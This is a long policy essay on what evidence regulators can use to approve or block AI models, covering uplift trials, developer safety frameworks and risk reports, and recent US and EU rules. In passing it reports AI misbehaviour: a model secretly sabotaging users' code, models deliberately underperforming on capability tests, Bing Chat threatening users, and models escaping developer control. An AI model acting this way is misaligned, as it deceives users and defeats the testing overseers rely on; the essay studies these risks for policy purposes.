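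A trial can understate the benefit of AI if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to 60 of them but cuts the other 40 to two hours each, reducing the total from 1,000 hours to 680, or by 32%. If the developer holds back 30 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only 70 tasks. AI reduces their total from 700 hours to 620, so the measured saving is only 11%. Randomising the 70 tasks does not correct this, because the developer removed the other 30 beforehand.

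Some developers also did something unrelated while an AI agent worked on a task, so neither they nor METR could easily tell how long the task had taken. Becker and colleagues thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they called their data very weak evidence of how much.

A regulator who required a control group without AI would have trouble recruiting regular AI users. In medicine, doctors can usually persuade patients to accept a placebo when nobody knows whether the new drug works, but people who already depend on a tool have much less reason to give it up. The trial may then recruit mainly people who don't value AI, and those in the control group may use it secretly.

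METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, researchers asked all participants to make the same model-training program run faster. They randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't hold back the jobs they least wanted to do with the weaker model.

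This design gives up some realism, since one programming job can't represent a whole research career. It also measures only the difference between two models, so a regulator could learn that a new model gives people a large additional advantage, but not how much advantage they already had.

### Guidelines for running these trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for researchers who face such problems. It starts from the premise that existing rules, including CONSORT-AI, mostly assume a fixed product in a medical setting and offer little guidance on control groups that use AI without disclosing it. The word "uplift" also has several meanings. RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Security Institute has used it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences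 between versions of a model.

The guidelines are based on five principles. Construct validity concerns whether the outcome measures what people care about. For example, a trial showing that students' essays improved would not show that the students had become better writers. Internal validity concerns whether access to AI caused the difference in outcomes. To protect it, researchers should use the same version of the model throughout the trial and check whether participants follow the rules. In the biology trial, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to some use of AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

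External validity requires researchers to state which people, tasks, settings and models their result covers. Under the guidelines, a single trial is evidence about one such combination, not AI in general. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the trial was large and precise enough to support its claims. Transparency, the last principle, requires enough detail for others to repeat the work. For a closed model, that means records of the prompts, settings and version, because outsiders can't inspect the model.

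These principles would improve most trials, but one of the statistical rules suits claims of benefit better than claims of harm. For a new causal claim, the guidelines set the significance threshold at 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. At that threshold, a useless product would have a 0.25% chance of appearing beneficial by luck, compared with 2.5% under the usual rule for a single drug trial. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers would need a trial about 70% larger.

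If the claim is that a model helps people do something dangerous, a regulator applying the same threshold would need stronger evidence to restrict a harmful model than researchers usually need to publish a finding. Under the guidelines, researchers should also report the size of an effect with its confidence interval. This is more useful here, because a regulator could look at the upper end of the interval and decide whether the public could tolerate that much additional risk.

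### Whether approval would delay too much

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the US government was considering a rule requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes how the White House soon softened this position. According to the Cato Institute, the executive order that followed was supposed to be voluntary, but the government turned to export controls when Anthropic decided to widen access to two of its models.

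*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies to Hassett's remark by blaming slow drug approval for many deaths. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after Europe did, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs cost thousands of lives a year. It argues that officials are blamed when an approved drug harms people, but rarely when patients die waiting for a drug. Since a model is often replaced after only 10 to 15 months, a long review could take up most of its useful life. Delay would also hold back the fields that might use it, from medical diagnosis to cybersecurity.

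The argument about timing is strong if every release has to wait for its own trial. Setting up and running the biology trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was under way. Even if the preparation were already complete, eight weeks of laboratory work would take up about 15% of the life of a model that lasted a year.

But the beta blocker example depends on the kind of evidence that the article argues against waiting for. Estimating how many people died for lack of a drug requires good evidence that the drug saves lives, and such evidence comes mainly from trials. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that regulators can't weigh AI's benefits against its harms until someone shows what those benefits are. Delaying a new model also deprives people only of its improvement over the models they can already use, not of the whole value of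 AI, though METR's pilot suggests that improvement may be large.

Others replied that waiting for harm is dangerous when the harm may be hard to contain. A news report reprinted by Encode, an advocacy group, raised this concern about models that can find weaknesses in computer systems. It also quoted people who were worried about a veto. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought approval would create a false sense of security, because a laboratory can't reproduce all the settings in which people will use a general-purpose model. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that some of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models internally. A barrier to release would not address those risks, and would lengthen the time when outsiders have no access. She thought it might be better to involve government experts early without letting them block a release.

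The organiser who wrote for METR proposed a compromise in which researchers would run in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and use cheaper tests for each release in between. They would use the trials to judge how far to trust the cheaper tests. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing some leading biology tests. Most of the expense was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly easy. The organiser considered skilled staff scarcer than money.

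This would avoid most of the delay, but it only works if the developer can undo the release. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for open-weight models. It is also stronger when the possible harm is so severe that even a few months of exposure would be unacceptable.

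### Rare disasters, determined users and whole societies

Trials are good at measuring average effects on defined tasks. They could measure how much faster accountants finish tax returns with a model, or whether patients using it choose the right level of care. Average effects are much less informative about the risk of a disaster that only a few people might cause. By the rule of three, a trial in which no participant could do enormous damage with a model's help would need about three million participants to show with 95% confidence that at most one user in a million could.

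Researchers could combine the result of an uplift trial with estimates of how many people attempt a crime and how often they succeed. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some terrible crime, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.01 a year, or one a century, and a model that doubles everyone's chances would raise it to one every 50 years. But the trial would measure only the doubling, and analysts would have to estimate the number of attempts and the original chance of success from very little data. The average effect may also be misleading, because a model that does nothing for most novices could help the few who are already close to succeeding.

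Determined users also adapt, while trial participants have to keep to the protocol. An attacker can try every available model, look up tricks that others have discovered, buy help and try again later with better software. A safeguard that withstands every participant could still fail once someone publishes a way around it. In the biology trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have used one to help with troubleshooting. Real offenders may learn to use the models better than that, or they may be less patient than paid volunteers. No trial has yet established which group does better.

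Effects on a whole society are hard to measure for a different reason. A trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, but both groups live in the same society. Suppose a model helps people write better job applications. In a trial, those who use it may get more interviews than those who don't. If everyone gets the model, employers will still have the same number of jobs to fill, so the gain may disappear. In that case, the trial result would not predict the effect on the country, even though it was accurate for the participants.

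Trials of persuasion can understate the risk. An average shift of 2 points would look small in a trial, but it could decide a close election if one widely used chatbot pushed millions of people the same way. If competing chatbots pushed in different directions, the effects might cancel out. A regulator cannot learn which would happen from a trial of individual users, because that depends on who controls the chatbots and how rivals, journalists and voters respond.

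Researchers can capture some of these wider effects by randomising schools, firms or towns instead of individuals, much as medical researchers randomise hospitals. They could give a model to every job seeker in half of a country's towns and see whether unemployment falls there, although some people would commute between the towns. This method doesn't work for a national election or a country's whole labour market, because no identical country exists to serve as the control group.

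## Process evidence in frontier model release decisions

Developers release frontier models based on their own tests and written policies, without waiting for trials like these. In most places, no authority has to approve the release.

### What a developer relies on

A developer usually starts from a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar documents. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which might include the ability to give someone with a basic science degree serious help in making a biological weapon. If the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it is supposed to add safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests)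 and tighter security for the model's weights.

Capability tests resemble the accuracy tests used on medical AI, except that the developer hopes for a low score. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to elicit the model's best performance and the model did not deliberately underperform. A high score is also ambiguous, since models that beat most virologists on a written test gave novices no detectable help in a laboratory. Once models score close to full marks, the test is saturated, and developers can no longer use it to rule out a capability.

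The developer then brings the evidence together in a risk report. Some risk reports contain a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the main claim is that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, the developer could argue that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but the classifiers stop people from accessing it. An outside reviewer can challenge a particular step, for example by finding a dangerous request that the classifiers miss.

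### The evidence on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published much of the evidence behind the decision:

| Item | What it covers | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Thresholds, and the safeguards that each one requires | Process |
| Capability tests | How well the model does tasks related to weapons, hacking and AI research | Performance |
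| Staff survey | Whether Anthropic's own researchers think the model could replace one of them | Opinion about performance |
| Safeguards | Classifiers and security for the weights | Process, plus performance tests of how often people get past them |
| Risk reports | Arguments that the remaining risk is small | Process, drawing on performance tests |
| Outside review | Whether the arguments hold up | Process |
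| Monitoring after release | Misuse and incidents that the company notices | The closest to outcome-based evidence, but with no comparison group |

One of the risk reports dealt with sabotage, the danger that the model would secretly work against the people using it, for instance by hiding flaws in their code. Anthropic gave an unredacted version to METR, which agreed that the risk was very low. Outside reviewers rarely get that much access, but METR got it only after the model's release. The version it first reviewed was dated 11 February, six days after the release, and it published its review on 12 March.

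METR's review of a second argument, about AI that automates AI research, came out on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the argument nor the review covered. These reviews could improve Anthropic's reports, which the company did revise, but could not affect the decision to release Opus 4.6.

A safety case can reach the wrong conclusion from correct evidence if it leaves out a route to harm. For example, if AI systems take over AI research, models could become more dangerous faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was small, partly because the model could not fully automate the work of Anthropic's researchers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that this overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If AI doubled the speed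 of research, a year's progress would take six months even though people still did part of the work.

METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. Developers in METR's 2025 trial, for example, believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had slowed them down.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, before the delayed rules for high-risk systems. Providers must write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying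 to make it misbehave. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lets developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. In many cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. The AI Office does not have to approve a report before the model is released, but the Commission can later order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

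California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

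New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's.

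All of these laws mainly require process evidence, and the EU's includes a duty to test. None sets a score that a model must reach or requires evidence that people are better off with the model than without it. They also leave the release decision to the developer, so they are not approval regulation.

SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary framework enforceable, because a developer that ignores its own published policy breaks the law. But the developer can rewrite the policy, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the state cannot require it to make stronger commitments.

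### Licensing in practice: the US government in 2026

The federal government went further than any of these laws on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order stated explicitly that it created no mandatory licensing or clearance. Just Security pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway, because it cited no statute that would allow one.

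Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Politico reported that officials decided on the controls during "a whirlwind series of phone calls" with company executives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government let both models return on 1 July.

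OpenAI followed on 26 June, confirming that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want this to become "the long-term default" but saw it as the best route to wider access.

The administration completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, also called the result de facto licensing. Conner wrote that outsiders still did not know basic facts, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments.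 In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell what standard of evidence the United States now applies. Officials may be carefully testing what a model can do, or they may be reacting to one alarming demonstration. An AI developer without access to the framework cannot know which tests would satisfy the government, whereas a drug company can plan its trials around the FDA's published guidance. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike. That matters because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* included the suspicion that this dispute, rather than fear of the model, explained the withdrawal.

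Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a programme presented as voluntary was really compulsory preapproval. Transformer accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to its doing so arbitrarily and after release. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objected to licensing in any form, because rules harden over time and protect established companies from new ones. Secrecy probably makes it even harder for new companies to compete, because a company whose executives can telephone senior officials is much more likely to work out unpublished rules than a start-up is.

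### How reliable the developers' evidence is

A safety framework is useful evidence about a release only if the developer will follow it even when doing so hurts its business. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to stop training or releasing more dangerous models if the required safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment but kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

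Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could put the strongest safeguards in place on its own. These reasons are serious. A pause by one company does little good if its customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards.

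Critics accepted some of this but worried about what would replace the commitment. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In November, signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision as one reason.

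Whether or not the change was wise, it also weakens frameworks as evidence. A regulator who read Anthropic's policy in January could have concluded that the company would stop at a certain point, and by March that conclusion would have been wrong. Anthropic can still choose to slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. But a regulator cannot count on a voluntary delay in advance.

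A different problem with the company's risk reports is whether they describe its work accurately. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report covering February to July. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its ratings for two of four types of risk, though none went above "low". It left the rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models had saturated its best tests. It also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

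That disclosure supports both sides of the argument about process evidence. For eleven months, Anthropic would have passed a check for whether it had classifiers, although the protection was incomplete. Yet the public learned about the gap only because Anthropic wrote a risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of these reports, changed his mind and wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it "did not have to disclose".

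Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that AI was writing a large majority of the code it added to its products and was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In November, METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

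The two estimates use different baselines, so they do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared its research with what its staff could do without AI, while METR compared the models' recent progress with their earlier progress. If progress doubled and AI caused three-quarters of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.75 times as fast, which is less than twice. METR's assessment also described October, three months after the period in Anthropic's report. But METR reviewed the August report separately and still found its estimate too low, so differences in timing and definition do not fully explain the disagreement.

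Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot settle the matter themselves and have to trust METR's judgement. The company said that publishing the evidence could help other developers speed up their AI research. That reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company whose rating is in dispute. METR has no legal power to demand documents or delay a model.

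Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Outside review therefore seems worthwhile even without legal force, though nobody outside the company can tell how much METR's work influenced the announcement.

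### Rules that make developers produce evidence

Anthropic chose to write its risk reports and to give METR access. Another developer might do neither, and regulators would then know less about the company they had most reason to worry about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments need process rules for this reason. It responds to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of a risk before anyone regulates it. Much of that evidence is inside the companies, which have little reason to collect or publish it unless a law makes them.

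One example is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft launched in 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers, who were building more powerful systems, could not learn from the mistake.

They also warn against being reassured by a record without failures. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Under the zero-failure calculation used for aircraft, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, with 95% confidence.

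The argument depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

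They list 15 goals for such rules. Developers would register frontier models with the government, assess the risks internally and through a third party, document security and shutdown procedures, and report incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study the risks. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully met nine of the goals and partly met five, while the United States had met only one, by having an AI safety institute. California has since written several of the other goals into law, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

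One objection is that these duties will become mere paperwork, a criticism Reed and colleagues made of the AI Act. Nine of the 15 goals require a company to document something, and it could meet all nine with long, cautious reports from which a regulator would learn almost nothing.

Casper and colleagues expected this and add two safeguards. Developers would give the authorities unredacted documents and publish redacted versions, and courts could compare one developer's documents with those of its competitors. A company that skipped a test all its rivals ran would then have trouble defending itself after an accident. But at present, companies often have an incentive not to document risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who describe a possible danger in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury.

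The first safeguard would help with the dispute over Anthropic's research, since a public authority could read what METR read without revealing it to competitors. It is less certain that the second would help. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined had adopted it, and comparing developers with one another does not help if they all neglect the same risk. Both safeguards need more detailed documents than the summaries in the FDA's precertification pilot, and officials and judges who can tell a good assessment from a poor one.

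Casper and colleagues also reply to the complaint that the duties would be too burdensome. They point out that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that a mistaken registration requirement would only make a company fill out some extra forms. This reply is convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for third-party assessments, which take skilled people and time and could delay a release if a law required developers to finish them first.

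Their argument supports collecting evidence but does not settle how much evidence a government should need before it stops a release. Blocking a model is a substantive decision, and by their reasoning, uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone it.

### Who assesses a model and what it takes to block one

Anthropic has given three answers to that question in six months. In June 2026 it published a policy framework that proposed testing modelled on aviation, with government power to block or reverse a release that fails. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasted this with a proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A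 rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its contents. Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation that differ from the bill on nearly every point.

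| | Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Amodei's plan (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | The company, plus government agencies or testers they license, plus evaluators embedded in the company |
| What the government must show to block it | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An unacceptable risk to the public |
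| Which causes count | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | No fixed list in the blocking principle |
| Who decides | A federal judge | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws on frontier AI | The bill would override many of them | States could go further in most areas |

Under the bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The EU's notified bodies also take payment from the companies they assess, but national governments designate them first. Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in its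 June framework, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the framework's safeguards against lenient evaluators.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department could not block a model itself. It would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, separate from the evaluators' findings, and the judge would not have to defer to that case or to those findings. The judge would have to consider how much harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the bill did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

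This is almost the reverse of drug approval. When the evidence is thin, a new drug stays off the market because the company has to prove its case, but the bill would keep a new model on the market because the government would have to prove its case.

Requiring that a risk be imminent makes proof harder still. Suppose evaluators estimate a 2% chance that someone will use a new model within a year to carry out an attack that kills 5,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the number in the bill, but a judge could reasonably decide that such an unlikely attack is not imminent. Capability tests and safety cases nearly always produce this kind of uncertain evidence, so the government might seldom be able to use the power. Politico also noted that none of the incidents reported over the summer, in which AI agents hacked or probed websites, seemed to have caused widespread deaths or more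 than $1 billion in damage.

The bill's supporters could answer that such limits matter because, in June, an administration in a dispute with a company forced two of the company's models off the market without publishing its evidence, and a judge might have stopped that. The bill would also bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic had come to worry more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Hashim still thought the bill improved in some ways on the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before the House of Representatives, including in its provisions on company security and automated AI research. Anthropic has since said it would rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

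Amodei's plan is much closer to approval regulation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and outside testing would be mandatory. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release, which addresses Helen Toner's concern that some of the worst risks arise before release. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. That would be just long enough for an eight-week laboratory study like the biology trial, if the researchers were ready to start on the first day.

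The weak point is the phrase "unacceptable risk". Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, but the blocking principle sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supported the power to block models but thought disputed judgement calls were unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so primitive. Partly for that reason, Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than make each decision depend on a safety case. An inspector can measure computing power without first agreeing with the company about how dangerous its model is.

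Amodei would also keep developers liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety rule. This is the most outcome-based part of the plan, because a court would examine harm that had already happened. Liability would give companies a reason to do more than complete the required documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that liability was vital but said it was not enough on its own. A company can compensate the victims of an ordinary accident but not those of a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and a court could hear the case only after the catastrophe had happened.

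## Approval schemes that combine kinds of evidence

A regulator that cannot wait for outcomes can still avoid relying only on a developer's documents. It can accept weaker evidence before release and require stronger evidence afterwards, or require different evidence for different uses. To design such a scheme well, it needs some idea of how much each kind of evidence should change its assessment.

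### What a pass is worth

Suppose that half of 200 new medical AI tools would help patients. An accuracy test passes 95 of the 100 helpful tools. It also passes 70 of the 100 useless ones, because an accurate tool may only give doctors answers they would have worked out anyway. Of the 165 tools that pass, 95 help, so a pass raises the chance that a tool helps from 50% to about 58%.

Suppose researchers instead test each of the 200 tools in a randomised trial that has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 2.5% chance of making a useless tool look helpful by luck. About 80 helpful tools and two or three useless ones would pass, so a tool that passes has about a 97% chance of helping.

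The figures are invented, but the rule behind them, Bayes' theorem, is general:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of helpful tools that pass ÷ share of useless tools that pass)

The ratio in brackets is about 1.4 for this accuracy test and 32 for the trial. A regulator can judge a process audit in the same way, as the two imaginary audits in the table show:

| Evidence | Helpful tools that pass | Useless tools that pass | Chance of helping after a pass | Chance of helping after a fail |
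|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Randomised trial | 80% | 2.5% | 97% | 17% |
| Lenient audit | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Demanding audit | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |

The pass rates for real audits are mostly unknown. To measure them, a regulator would have to audit well-run and badly run companies and then run outcome trials of products from both, which the FDA's precertification pilot did not do. The rates also depend on what the regulator is trying to establish. An audit may provide almost no evidence that a tool helps patients but good evidence that the company will notice a faulty update.

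Researchers know more about a trial's rates because they largely choose them. They set the 2.5% pass rate for useless tools with their significance threshold. They set the 80% pass rate for helpful tools with the number of patients they enrol, although this rate also depends on guessing the size of the benefit correctly. Bias can make both rates wrong. If a badly run trial passed 20% of useless tools, a positive result would mean only an 80% chance that the tool was helpful.

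A regulator also needs stronger evidence in a field where most products don't work. If only one new tool in ten helps patients, passing the accuracy test raises the chance that a tool helps to just 13%, while a positive trial raises it to 78%.

As the last column shows, failing an accuracy test in this example counts against a tool slightly more than failing the trial, because the trial misses a fifth of the helpful tools. Accuracy tests are also much cheaper, so it makes sense to run them first and hold trials only for the tools that pass.

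### Clearance first and outcome trials later

Abulibdeh and colleagues, who found only three AI devices with a trial of patient-centred outcomes, proposed a sequence of this type. In phase 0, before clearance, the maker would test the device on stored data from a wide range of patients and report who those patients were. In phase 1, around the time of clearance, the maker would study at least 500 patients in working clinics to check that the device is safe and that staff can use it. Phase 2, after clearance, would be an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, with planned comparisons between patient groups.

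The reasons for these numbers are weak. The researchers defended the figure of 500 by pointing out that nearly three-quarters of existing trials were smaller. That shows the rule would change current practice, but not that 500 patients are enough. The figure of 2,000 is too low for many tools. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of a bad outcome from 10% to about 6.5%. If the outcome is death and the usual rate is 1%, the tool would have to prevent more than nine deaths in ten for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the benefit. It would be better to calculate the size of each trial from the benefit the maker claims.

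Abulibdeh and colleagues suggested that public research grants could support phase 1. They also wanted insurers to pay for devices according to proven benefit instead of regulatory status, which would give makers a commercial reason to finish phase 2. They would require makers to revalidate a device if monitoring revealed a problem such as drift, but they did not specify a penalty for a maker that never ran the outcome trial.

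In 1992, after years of pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can start selling such a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial at its own expense. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or if the company does not conduct it with reasonable diligence.

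Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows how slowly an approval can be withdrawn after a confirmatory trial fails. The FDA approved it in 2011 because fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks, a surrogate for the health of their babies. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal the next year. The company contested the proposal, and doctors could still prescribe the drug until the approval ended in April 2023, about four years after the trial failed.

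The early approval had also made the trial harder to run. American women could get the drug without joining a study that might give them a placebo. Most of the women who joined lived in other countries, so the company could argue that the result might not apply to Americans. Hospitals that had already bought an AI tool might be just as reluctant to join a trial in which half of them had to switch it off.

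Congress addressed some of these problems in the same 2022 law that authorised change control plans for devices. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it can withdraw that approval through a faster procedure. A scheme for AI devices should copy both provisions.

If the regulator clears all 165 imaginary tools that pass the accuracy test, patients get 95 helpful tools years earlier than if makers had to finish trials first, but they also get 70 useless ones. If a third of the makers never complete their trials, about 23 useless tools stay in use indefinitely. If instead every maker completes a trial and the regulator withdraws every tool without a positive result, about 19 of the 95 helpful tools are withdrawn because their trials missed the benefit. Before withdrawing a tool, the regulator should therefore check whether the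 trial ruled out a worthwhile benefit or was too small to detect one.

### Testing devices as if they were doctors

In August 2026 the FDA began considering a different combination for devices that use generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients. It published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it described as neither guidance nor a policy proposal. It left open whether it would need new legal powers.

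The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first axis is how independently the function acts. The least independent functions provide information, such as a heart disease risk score, without recommending anything. Functions at the next level direct someone to act, followed by those that act under a clinician's supervision and then those that act alone. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

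Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes some of the FDA's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high. A device that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation would not lower its position. Sending everyone to an emergency department would count as a harm, so a developer could not make a chatbot look safe just by making it extremely cautious.

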